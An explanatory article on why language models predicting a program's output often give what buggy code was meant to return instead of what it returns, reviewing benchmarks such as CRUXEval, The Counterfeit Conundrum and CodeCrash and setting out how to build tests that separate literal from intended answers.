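# Making Language Models Execute Code as Written: Instructions, Execution Traces, State Tables and Real Interpreters

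## What it means to execute code literally

To execute code literally is to work out what a program does exactly as written, mistakes included. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt this by reading a program and stating its output, without running anything. The following function, in the programming language Python, contains a mistake:

```python
def total(xs):
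    """return the sum of all items"""
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        s = s + xs[i]
    return s
```

The function takes a list of numbers, `xs`. Python counts positions in a list from 0, so the first item of [4, 7, 2, 5] is `xs[0]` and the last is `xs[3]`. The expression `range(1, len(xs))` produces the whole numbers from 1 up to, but not including, the length of the list. For four items that means 1, 2 and 3. Position 0 never comes up, so the function leaves out the first item. On [4, 7, 2, 5] the run goes like this:

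| Step | i | xs[i] | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | none | none | 0 |
| first pass | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| second pass | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| third pass | 3 | 5 | 14 |

The function then returns 14. This is the literal answer, the output the code produces on the given input when run exactly as written. The intended answer is 18, the output the code would produce if it did what its name and description suggest. For any non-empty list, the two answers differ by the value of the first item, so a list that begins with 0 gives the same result either way and can't be used to tell which answer someone worked out. An input on which the two answers differ is called a discriminating input.

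Each row of the table records the program state at one moment of the run, which consists of the values of all variables and the position in the code. An execution trace is the sequence of these states from the first step to the last.

### Why a model can answer 18

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It keeps track of the current state and, for each statement, applies a fixed rule that changes the state. The rule for `range(1, 4)` always yields 1, 2 and 3. No rule depends on the meaning of the word "total", and Python stores the quoted description as text but doesn't use it in the calculation. These rules can only produce 14, not 18, and the output would be the same if the function were renamed `banana` and the description were deleted.

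A language model has no such rules to apply. In the first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and it answers by producing a likely continuation of the prompt, which is all the text before its answer. When the prompt contains `total(xs)`, the name, the description, the four numbers and the familiar shape of a summing loop all affect which continuation is likely, and nearly all of them make 18 more likely. Only one character, the `1` in `range(1, len(xs))`, makes 18 less likely.

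In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this kind of training that a model's accuracy would depend on how probable the right answer is as text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Given 29 letters to count, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, which is neither the correct answer, 490.2, nor the Fahrenheit figure. So an unfamiliar task can draw a model towards the familiar answer, or it can simply make the model less accurate.

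Buggy code may also be improbable text. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reported that statistical language models, much simpler than today's, rated buggy code as significantly less probable than ordinary code, and that the difference shrank once the bugs were fixed. If that carries over to `total(xs)`, the loop a model rates most probable is the corrected one. Neither of these works measured how often models give the intended output of code instead of its actual output. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) did, and found that most models of the time often gave the correct program's output for a subtly wrong program, though GPT-4 did so less often than the others.

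More recent evidence points the same way. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open-source coding models the formal rules of a programming language and asked whether a program would run to the end or halt on an error and, if it halted, which rule it broke. Accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters changed the rules so that keywords no longer worked in the usual way. Even with the rules supplied, the models relied on patterns from their training. The paper used a broader measure, accuracy on whether programs halt, and did not report how often the models gave the intended answer.

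### Working in steps, and calling an interpreter

A model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, in text called a scratchpad. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write an execution trace before giving a Python program's output. The trace listed each line executed and the values of the local variables after it. They expected this to help partly because a model that answers immediately does a fixed amount of computation however many steps the problem has, while each written step adds more. The written values also stay in the text, where later steps can use them.

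Chain-of-thought prompting produces similar behaviour without any training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the prompt contains a few questions with solutions worked out in ordinary sentences, and the model answers a new question in the same way. One question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only final answers, but when they showed worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

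A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models have become mainstream since January 2025. In the first well-known case, this training did not remove the bias toward probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the earlier work on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

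A plausible reason, which they raise themselves, is that the chain of thought is also generated text. For `total(xs)`, the model can make the error in the first line of that text. If it writes "i takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3", it will get 18 instead of the literal answer, even if it adds correctly from there.

The remaining option is to take the calculation away from the model. A tool call is a request that a model writes in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. If the tool is a Python interpreter and the model sends it `total(xs)` unchanged, it returns 14. The risk is then that the model sends the wrong code. *DuET* (2026), which combines simulated and real runs, notes that a model simulating a run can write plausible intermediate steps that are wrong, whereas when a machine runs code that the model wrote, the errors are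 in the code. Program of thoughts, a prompting method in which the model writes a program for a question and an interpreter runs it, is exposed to this second kind of error.

### Three outcomes

*ReMind* (2025) defines the task as predicting the true output O of a program P on an input I by reasoning alone, without access to anything that could run P. The model's prediction Õ is correct if Õ = O.

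Studying answers drawn from intent also requires the program P\* that the author meant to write, and its output O\* on the same input. On a discriminating input, O and O\* differ, so a prediction Õ is the literal answer if Õ = O, the intended answer if Õ = O\*, and otherwise another wrong answer. For `total([4, 7, 2, 5])`, the literal answer is 14 and the intended answer is 18. Other wrong answers include 13, which a slip in addition might give, and 9, which comes from stopping one position early. A model could also wrongly include the upper end of the range, in which case it would look for `xs[4]`, which does not exist, and report a crash.

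The two kinds of error do different harm. Someone who expects 18 will probably look again if told 13, but has no reason to if told 18, so the check misses the bug.

They also call for different remedies. An instruction not to correct the code won't help a model that adds badly. Writing out the steps may fix the addition, but the model may still start the loop at 0. Accuracy alone can hide these differences. Suppose a model gives 60 literal answers, 30 intended answers and 10 others over 100 trials on discriminating inputs, and after a change to the prompt it gives 60, 10 and 30. An experiment that reports only accuracy would show no effect, because accuracy is 60% both times. But the intended-answer rate, the share of those trials in which the model gives the intended answer, has fallen from 30% to 10%.

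The classes group answers without identifying what caused them. A model that only gets the start of `range(1, 4)` wrong will also output 18, whatever the function is called.

### When the literal answer is the one to give

Debugging is the obvious case, because a programmer with a failing test already knows what the code should do and needs to know what it does. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) makes this point about maintenance work generally, which can depend on understanding how a buggy program behaves on the input that makes it fail. Some evidence links the same ability to successful repair by models. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) had three models write patches for bugs and also predict which lines a failing test would execute. When a patch passed the tests, the model's predictions about the original buggy program were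 more accurate on average. This is only a correlation, and it might arise because some bugs are easier both to follow and to fix.

Grading and code review have the same requirement. If a student hands in `total(xs)` and the grader relies on a model that answers 18, the student gets full marks for a function that drops the first item. The requirement can also apply to written procedures outside programming. An organisation looking for gaps in a checklist needs someone to follow it as written, because a reader who fills in a missing step won't report the gap.

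Many requests call for the result the code was meant to produce, not the one it literally produces. A person who pastes in the function and asks what their four expenses come to wants 18. A person who asks for a cleaner version of the function probably wants it to return 18 too. Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes a related argument about the rules it gives its own models. It says fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, so it mostly prefers to explain its reasons and rely on judgement. That argument is about instructions to a model, not simulating code, but the trade-off is similar.

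Silent repair, in which the model corrects the given code without being asked and without saying so, helps almost nobody. A model can usually avoid choosing between the actual and intended results by reporting that the function returns 14, that its description implies 18, and that the loop skips the first item.

### CRUXEval

Output prediction means stating what a program returns for a given input without running it. The standard academic test is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the matching output. Models are prompted to give the output even where the function is wrong. In a second task, input prediction, the model is given the output and must find any input that produces it.

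Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote about 102,000 small functions and inputs to try on them. Each function was built around one of 69 standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. The researchers ran the functions to get the true outputs, then filtered out any with heavy arithmetic, randomness or uncaught errors. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without notes, and drew 800 at random from those that remained.

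In 2024, GPT-4 predicted the outputs of functions correctly 63% of the time when it answered directly and 81% with chain-of-thought prompting. Frontier models now get nearly all of the original test right, and Spiess and colleagues measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they made ten new inputs for each of 684 of the functions, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 dropped to about 80% and was right on every input for only 56% of the functions. They also collected inputs that make the functions crash, which the original benchmark leaves out and for which the literal answer is an error message. Under the original prompt, which does not mention errors, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in about 15% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in about 49%.

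CRUXEval scores answers only as right or wrong. Some wrong answers are plainly slips, as when GPT-4 judged that the string "uMeGndkGh" ends in "kG". Others are harder to classify. One function takes a list of five numbers and appends four more, picking each by its distance from the end of the list, which moves as the list grows. On [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] it returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is the original list followed by a copy of its last four items. It may have lost track of the state, or it may have given the result that a programmer who wrote such a loop would probably have wanted. There is no way to tell which, because every function in the benchmark is named `f`. If this one had been named `repeat_tail`, the same answer would count as following the programmer's intent.

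## Finding what in the code suggests the wrong answer

To measure intended answers, which CRUXEval cannot do, an experimenter needs programs that attempt a known problem and get it slightly wrong.

### Wrong solutions to familiar problems

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu and colleagues collected such programs from language models. Three families of open models from 2023, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, wrote many solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and to 130 interview problems from the website LeetCode. The researchers kept the wrong solutions that came close and called them counterfeits. A HumanEval counterfeit had to pass more than a tenth of the tests, and a LeetCode one had to finish in time without crashing.

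They then asked models for the output of correct and counterfeit programs, in seven sets of between 694 and 1,964 questions. They removed the problem descriptions and any programs that ran for a long time or needed heavy arithmetic, but kept the function names. As in CRUXEval, the prompt asked for the actual output even if the function was incorrect. For models that answered directly, the prompt also included a solved example in which a function named `add_one` adds 2, so an input of 17 gives 19.

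One counterfeit is meant to check whether the brackets in a string match. It begins like this:

```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
    # the remaining lines check the brackets properly
```

On the string `()`, the literal answer is False and the intended answer is True. GPT-4's written steps identified the closing bracket but said the function would not return False because the bracket came after an opening one. The code contains no such exception, though a correct bracket checker would need one.

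Because a counterfeit passes some tests, Gu and colleagues could separate the inputs where its output is right from those where it is wrong. Models did much worse on the second group, called discriminating inputs. The researchers also measured the intended-answer rate, which is how often a model gave the correct program's output on these inputs. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 did so frequently, and in some of the tests more often than they gave the literal answer. GPT-4 did so less, but still on a sizable number of questions. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

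This is the most direct evidence that models answer from what the code is meant to do, though it has a weakness. A function like `correct_bracketing` can return only True or False, so when the code as written and the intended function give different results, any wrong True or False answer matches the intended one, even if the model only made a slip in tracing the code. The experiment also doesn't show which cue led to the intended answer, since the function name, the familiar shape of the solution and any comments inside the code were all present.

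Models did no worse on their own counterfeits than on those of other models, so whatever misled them wasn't specific to the model that wrote the program. When the researchers showed the problem description and asked whether a program was correct, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and most of their errors were on the counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. A model that misses a mistake even with the description available is unlikely to follow the mistaken code as written when it simulates it. Altered versions of famous algorithms, which come up again with line-by-line traces, create the same difficulty.

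### Changing one cue at a time

Another approach is to take a program with a known output, add or remove one cue, and see whether accuracy changes. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CODECRASH* with 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench questions use 85 LeetCode solutions written by people. They first deleted all comments to get a clean baseline, then altered each program and ran it to check that it still returned the same value.

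Some alterations change only the structure of the code. One replaces names with neutral ones such as `f` and `Var_1`. Another rewrites conditions in a roundabout way, so `if a < b` might become `if (lambda: a < b)()`. A third inserts code that doesn't affect the result, such as branches that can never run, infinite loops in uncalled functions, and global variables that share a name with local ones.

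The rest add misleading text. Here is `total(xs)` with an example of each kind, though Lam and colleagues tested them separately:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0  # this variable is never used again
    print("The loop does not affect the result.")
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        s = s + xs[i]
    return s  # The return value is 18
```

The comment on `s` and the printed message are both false. The last comment is a "hint", a plausible but wrong statement of the output for the particular input in the question. GPT-4o wrote the misleading text, and the researchers checked that it was wrong.

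They tested seventeen models, nearly all from 2024: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, three from Google, one from DeepSeek, four of Meta's Llama models and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. When these answered directly, they lost the following amounts of accuracy on average, in percentage points:

| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
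| code with no effect | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| all three of the above | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| wrong hint about the output | 7.1 | 17.8 |

The results in the first row differ because CRUXEval's functions are already named `f`, whereas those in LiveCodeBench have names like `minimumCost`, so removing the names took away more information. These programs are correct, so the names were accurate and had been helping the models. In a buggy program, relying on names would lead models to the intended answer rather than the actual output, but this is an inference, because CodeCrash contains no buggy programs.

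Conditions written in a roundabout way barely lowered accuracy, so awkward code alone doesn't explain the losses. Misleading text lowered it much more, though the most harmful kind varied by model. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to misleading comments and 32 to wrong hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 to comments and 13 to hints. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones from the same developer, except among Google's. In a separate test on Qwen models, accuracy fell further as the researchers added more misleading comments.

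Chain-of-thought prompting helped most against wrong hints, reducing the average loss from 20% to 6% of baseline accuracy. GPT-4o answered about 94% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly without the hint and 95% with it. The loss from misleading comments fell from 24% to 15%, but the loss from print statements fell only from 24% to 20%. Lam and colleagues found that models often copied the printed messages into their written steps and then reasoned from them. Simulating a run requires going through the print statements, which may be why their text was harder to ignore.

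*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the same paper, reports an overall loss of 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% with chain of thought, and attributes it to overreliance on natural language. The earlier version has almost identical averages, and half of their weight goes to the combined structural changes, which include useless code as well as neutral names. The overall figures therefore measure fragility in general, and the separate losses for comments and hints are better evidence about misleading text.

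### Were the wrong answers the hinted ones?

CodeCrash measures only accuracy, so the drops it reports include both cases where models adopt what the text suggests and cases where they lose track of the code because there is more to read.

Some of the loss must be of the second kind. Code with no effect suggests no particular output, yet adding it lowered scores on CRUXEval by 8 points. Many of the misleading comments don't suggest a particular output either. A comment that a variable is unused, for example, might lead a model to skip a line, and the result could then be almost anything.

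With hints, adoption of the suggested value is much more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large loss came from a single comment that stated a value, while comments throughout the program had reduced its accuracy far less. In slides for the paper, Lam and colleagues distinguish distraction from rationalisation, in which a model constructs an argument for the hinted value. They show a response from Qwen2.5-72B that has both. A case study can show that this happens, but not how often. Counting how often models give the hinted value would be easy, since each hint names exactly one value and a program could compare it with the model's answer.

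The results for input prediction, the second task in CRUXEval, also suggest that models act on the comments. Misleading comments did not lower accuracy there, and raised it by about 4% on average when models answered directly. The task usually has several acceptable inputs, so a model that relies on a comment and ignores part of the code can still produce one of them. Lam and colleagues found an example in which GPT-4o did this.

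### Runaway reasoning

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models released in early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They were right more than 93% of the time on the unaltered programs, and the structural changes lowered their accuracy by less than two points. On LiveCodeBench, wrong hints lowered accuracy by about one point or less for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but by 20 points for o3-mini at its low effort setting and 28 at its high one, so a longer chain of thought made the hints more harmful. Some of the high-effort responses reached the limit of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may account for part of the difference.

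QwQ-32B kept its accuracy, but its responses got much longer. The average response to a LiveCodeBench question grew from about 1,500 tokens to 3,700, and on 4 of the 479 questions the response exceeded 32,000. In one of those four, the code returned −1, but a comment hinted that the answer was 12. QwQ-32B correctly worked out −1 near the start, then reached the comment and began looking for a way to get 12. It ran through the code repeatedly, tried possibilities one by one, and produced explanations that had no basis in the program. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" became more frequent as the response went on, with their running total growing roughly as the square of the response's length. The response ended in more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm".

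This failure is rare, and it differs from giving the intended answer because QwQ-32B had the literal answer but never settled on it. A stale comment can therefore make a model use much more computation even when the model recognises that the comment is wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-72B wrote slightly shorter chains as the number of misleading comments rose, which Lam and colleagues interpret as reaching conclusions before analysing the code properly.

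### Names that have changed their meaning

In Python a program can reassign the names of built-in functions. `len` normally gives the length of a list and `print` displays it. After the line

```python
len, print = print, len
```

the two have swapped, so `print([4, 7, 2])` returns 3 and `len([4, 7, 2])` displays the list. Here the cue is the ordinary meaning of a word that appears in nearly every Python program.

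Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test from such swaps. They took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a description and at least two built-in functions, and put a line before each function to swap two of its built-ins. They then computed the probability that a model assigned to each of two continuations: the original body, which the swap made wrong, and the same body with the two names exchanged, which is correct.

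Every model gave the wrong continuation the higher probability every time. The models included GPT-3, OpenAI's code model Codex, and open models from Meta, Google and Salesforce. Among the GPT-3 models and Meta's, the larger ones preferred the wrong continuation more strongly, a pattern called inverse scaling. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend. The experimenters couldn't get probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Hints over several rounds of conversation didn't help GPT-4 find the right continuation.

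Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the chat models' scores mean they consistently chose the usual version. The zero for the older models is harder to interpret because the wrong bodies were real code from public repositories, and the models may have seen some of them word for word in training. Training also rewards models for assigning a higher probability to familiar text, and doing so doesn't show that a model would miscalculate the output of a program with a swap in it. The experiment tested only the choice between pieces of code, not output prediction.

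More recent work has found related weaknesses but has not repeated this test. The closest is the 2026 experiment on program exit codes, in which open coding models lost accuracy when keywords no longer worked in the usual way. *Code over Words*, by Xu, Yin and colleagues, gave models tasks whose written rules contradict common associations, such as a rule that lava is safe. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, as in 2023. Redefined names probably still cause trouble for some models, but neither result shows how a 2026 model would score on swapped Python built-ins.

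### A checklist for a given program

The experiments suggest looking for the following before trusting a model's account of what a program returns.

- Read the name of the function without its body. If the name and the input are enough to write down an output, as with `total` and [4, 7, 2, 5], then a model can produce that output without using the code. Do the same for variables with names like `maximum` or `is_valid`.
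- Look for text that states a result. An example in the description, a comment such as "returns 18" or an expected value in a nearby test can act as a hint. So can the question itself, if it mentions the output that someone was hoping for.
- Check comments and printed messages against the lines they describe, especially any that call a line unused or unimportant.
- Ask whether the program resembles a textbook exercise or an interview problem. If it does, compare it with the standard solution and mark every difference. Starting values, loop limits, comparison signs and early returns deserve the most attention, because a change of one character there can change the output.
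- Search for built-in names on the left of an equals sign, and for parameters or imported functions that reuse a familiar name. `sum = max` is legal Python.
- Note any code that can't run, and any global variable that shares its name with a local one.

For each cue, it helps to work out what answer it suggests and whether the code gives a different answer for the given input. If the two agree, the cue does no harm for that input.

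### Stripping comments and using neutral names

Both remedies change the program before the model sees it. Applied to the running example, they give this:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in range(1, len(a)):
        b = b + a[c]
    return b
```

It still returns 14 on [4, 7, 2, 5], but nothing in the wording now refers to a sum of all items.

Stripping comments is the safer change. Python ignores them, so deleting them can't alter the output. The baseline programs in CodeCrash had no comments, so deleting the misleading ones restores those programs exactly and recovers all the lost accuracy. Telling a model to ignore the comments is much less reliable. With chain of thought on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92% on the clean programs and 70% on those with misleading comments. An instruction to ignore comments and other non-code elements raised the second score only to 82%. When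 models answered directly, the same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score by two points and the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B by less than one.

Automatic stripping can miss some of the text. In Python, the description under a function's first line (the docstring) is a string, so a tool that removes only comments will leave it in place. Printed messages are part of the program's behaviour, so they have to stay if someone wants to know what appears on the screen. Someone who wants only the returned value can usually delete them. Stripping also removes truthful comments, which may help a model follow a difficult passage.

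Neutral names have a larger drawback, which is that they can lower accuracy. In CodeCrash they lowered it by 8 points on LiveCodeBench, and by more than 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, also loses accuracy when names are replaced. Names help a model keep track of what each variable holds. They also seem to help it tell working code from clutter, which CodeCrash gives as the reason useless code did less damage in LiveCodeBench, where the meaningful names remained.

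Those losses come from correct programs, where the name suggests the right answer. On a discriminating input the name suggests the wrong answer, so renaming could lower the intended-answer rate while making other errors more common. CodeCrash can't show whether renaming would help overall, so asking about both versions is a sensible precaution. If a model answers 18 for `total` and 14 for `f`, the name probably influenced the first answer, although answers can also vary between attempts at the same version.

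Neither remedy changes the code's familiar structure, and a loop that adds up items still looks like a sum whatever names it uses. Gu and colleagues had already removed the problem descriptions from their counterfeits, and models still gave the output the code was meant to produce.

Renaming can also introduce errors. Every use of a name has to change together, including in the call, and some Python programs look up functions or variables by their names as text, so renaming breaks them. With swapped built-ins, whoever does the renaming has to work out which function each name now refers to, which is already part of executing the code. Lam and colleagues checked their altered programs by running them, but anyone who can do that can also run the original program and get the literal answer without asking a model.

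## Building a test that separates literal from intended answers

Anyone who can run a program can use it to test a model. The test needs a buggy program and a version that does what the programmer meant. Correct programs alone are not enough, because their literal and intended answers are the same.

Suppose someone repairs `total(xs)` so that the loop starts at 0. On [4, 7, 2, 5] it now returns 18, and a model can reach 18 by following the loop or by reading the name and adding up the list. A model that ignored the loop and summed the list correctly would get a perfect score on this function, however many inputs the experimenter tried. High accuracy on correct programs, or on a benchmark like CRUXEval that defines no intended answer, is therefore weak evidence that a method suppresses answers drawn from intent. Accurate names help models with correct code, so a method that stops a model from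 relying on names could even lower its score on correct code while making it more reliable on buggy code.

### From a bug and its fix to a set of questions

The procedure starts with a buggy program and a fix that a person wrote. The experimenter runs both on many inputs and keeps the inputs on which the outputs differ. The buggy program's output is the literal answer and the fixed program's output is the intended one. If `total_fixed` is the repaired function, the core of it is a few lines:

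```python
questions = []
for xs in inputs:
    literal = run(total, xs)
    intended = run(total_fixed, xs)
    if literal != intended:
        questions.append((xs, literal, intended))
```

Here `run` is a helper that returns a function's output, or the name of the error if the function crashes. The experimenter then gives the model only the buggy program and one saved input, and compares the model's answer with both stored outputs.

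| Input | `total` | `total_fixed` | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 7, 2, 5] | 14 | 14 | no |
| [4, 7, 2, 5] | 14 | 18 | yes |
| [5, 7, 2, 5] | 14 | 19 | better not |

The first list begins with 0, so it can't separate the literal answer from the intended one. The last list can, but a model that wrongly leaves out the last item instead of the first also gets 14, and so gets credit for a misreading. On [4, 7, 2, 5], the same mistake gives 13. Inputs are more useful when the likely mistakes match neither stored answer. Functions that return only True or False can't meet this condition, so they belong in a separate group or outside the test.

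The inputs also have to be ones the author planned for. If a problem allows only positive numbers, the fixed program's output on a negative number is not an intended answer.

### RunBugRun

Many pairs of this kind exist because programming contests keep every attempt. *RunBugRun* (Prenner and Robbes, 2023) contains about 450,000 of them in eight languages, collected for research on automatic bug fixing. The pairs come from Project CodeNet, an IBM collection of more than 13 million submissions to two contest websites, AIZU and AtCoder. Each pair consists of a rejected program and an accepted one that the same person submitted for the same problem, and the two differ by no more than about six tokens (here the names, numbers and symbols that make up code). In almost a third of the pairs, the difference is a single token.

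One of the programs, written in Go, is meant to print 6 and stop. It is missing a `break` statement, which ends a loop early, so it prints 6, 4 and 2. The literal answer is therefore 6, 4 and 2, and the intended answer is 6.

The contest sites keep their tests secret, so Prenner and Robbes assembled others. They took about 9,000 examples from the problem descriptions and 330,000 tests from CodeContests, a dataset built to train a code-writing model. For 111 problems with few or no tests, they wrote scripts to generate random legal inputs. They then ran 10 to 15 accepted programs on each input and kept it only if all the programs gave the same output. An experimenter who wants new inputs can use the same method, which establishes the intended answer more reliably than one person's fix does.

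*RunBugRun* ran every program, more than 130 million executions in all, and discarded any pair in which the buggy program passed every test or the fixed one failed any. Each remaining pair therefore has at least one discriminating input, a test that the buggy program fails. According to the project's page, the current release has over 700,000 pairs in nine languages. Its database holds both versions of each program and the expected outputs, but the table for individual runs starts empty, so the experimenter has to run the buggy programs to get their literal answers.

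The dataset serves bug fixing, and using it for this other purpose takes some care:

- Prenner and Robbes checked for programs whose output changes from run to run, but only among the fixed versions in the validation and test sets. The buggy ones need the same check, since a program with no stable output has no single literal answer.
- About 15% of the Python fixes change what the program prints. The answer checker must not ignore capitals or punctuation, or it will treat some literal and intended answers as equal.
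- They removed every pair with a program that ran past three seconds, so a program that never ends, which a buggy loop can easily produce, won't appear.
- Contest programs are short and tend to use names like `N` and `A`. They contain fewer cues than a function called `total`, and a model that does well on them might still do badly on code with descriptive names. The database includes the problem descriptions, so an experimenter can add the description as a comment and measure how much it matters.
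- The submissions are public, and a model may have met them in training. New inputs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Many pairs also come from the same problem. Prenner and Robbes deliberately spread the submissions for each problem over their training and test sets. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, separated the sets more strictly when they trained models to fix bugs. Their Python set, built from RunBugRun, has 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples, and no problem appears in both groups. Anyone who trains a model to simulate code should also keep the training and test problems separate. For a test of an existing model, the simplest choice is one pair per problem and one input per pair.

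### The three rates

Every answer to one of the saved questions is literal, intended or other. With *n* trials, the three rates are

- literal-answer rate = literal answers / *n*
- intended-answer rate = intended answers / *n*
- other-answer rate = all remaining answers / *n*

and they sum to 1. The literal-answer rate is ordinary accuracy, restricted to these inputs. An answer that breaks off or that nobody can interpret counts as "other". Dropping it would flatter any method that often fails to finish.

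Here is an invented example with 200 buggy programs and one input for each. The arithmetic prompt tells the model to check every calculation, and the suspicion prompt warns it that the code may not do what it seems to do.

| Invented data | Literal | Intended | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 110 (55%) | 46 (23%) | 44 (22%) |
| arithmetic prompt | 140 (70%) | 46 (23%) | 14 (7%) |
| suspicion prompt | 104 (52%) | 32 (16%) | 64 (32%) |

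The arithmetic prompt raises accuracy by 15 points, entirely by reducing slips, and leaves the rate of intended answers unchanged. It is the best of the three prompts for many purposes, but the model's answers would still mislead someone hunting for bugs as often as before. The suspicion prompt lowers the intended-answer rate by 7 points, but accuracy falls slightly, perhaps because the model now answers as if the code had bugs that aren't there.

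The rate of intended answers should be calculated over all trials, not just wrong answers. Both prompts produce 46 intended answers, but these make up 51% of the 90 wrong answers under the plain prompt and 77% of the 60 under the arithmetic prompt. Dividing by wrong answers would therefore make the arithmetic prompt seem to increase the model's tendency to follow intent, although it only removed other errors.

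### Controls

The most useful control is a fixed version of the buggy program, given the same input. It has nearly the same length and difficulty, but its name matches what the code does. If a model gets 95% of the fixed programs right and 55% of the buggy ones, it can evidently follow code of that size, and something about the bugs is causing the extra errors. Gu and colleagues made a looser version of this comparison, with five correct and five counterfeit programs for each problem.

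The fixed program also helps estimate how many "intended" answers are accidents. A model that simply misreads where a loop starts will sometimes turn `total` into `total_fixed`, but it should also sometimes turn `total_fixed` into `total`. The experimenter can count how often the model gives the buggy program's output when given the fixed one. If that happens in 3% of trials and the reverse happens in 23%, careless reading alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The correction is imperfect because some slips are more likely in one direction, but it takes little work and can be done with the stored outputs.

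Testing a copy of the buggy program with names like `f` and `a` shows how much of the effect comes from the original names. The comments should stay the same in both versions so that only the names differ.

Every method should get the same token budget. Otherwise, a long trace may beat a one-line answer because of its length rather than its format. A 2,000-token trace, for example, should be compared with 2,000 tokens of free reasoning. With reasoning models, the experimenter can set the same token limit and effort level for each method and report how many tokens the model used.

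Tools must be off when the model is meant to simulate the code itself. Some chat services can run Python in the background, and the test would then measure the interpreter instead of the model. Checking the log for tool calls is safer than asking the model not to make any.

Finally, a crash is a valid literal answer. Damani and colleagues print a buggy program from their dataset that contains, in shortened form, the line `A = [...].sort()`. Python's `sort` rearranges a list but returns nothing, so `A` doesn't hold a list, and the program stops with a `TypeError` when it tries to read the first item. One of the models they trained fixed a different mistake in the program and left that line unchanged. Such cases are useful because the intended answer is an ordinary number and the literal one is an error, which makes them easy to tell apart. Among the errors that Prenner and Robbes recorded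 for Python, a third were `NameError`s, which a misspelt variable can cause. A model that overlooks the misspelling, as people do, will report the intended answer.

The prompt has to include a warning that the program may crash and instructions for reporting it, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed to identify errors when the prompt left these out. The warning should accompany every program, including the fixed ones, or it becomes a hint that the program crashes. The type of error is enough for scoring, as the exact message can change between versions of Python.

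### Comparing two prompts

In the invented data, the intended answers fell from 46 to 32 between the plain prompt and the suspicion prompt. Both prompts faced the same 200 programs, so the comparison should be item by item:

| Invented data | Suspicion prompt: intended | Suspicion prompt: not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: intended | 24 | 22 |
| Plain prompt: not intended | 8 | 146 |

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the items on which the prompts disagree. Call the two counts *b* = 22 and *c* = 8. If the prompts were equally likely to produce intended answers, each of these 30 items would be like a coin toss, and the split should be near 15 to 15. The usual statistic is

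(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 14² / 30 ≈ 6.5

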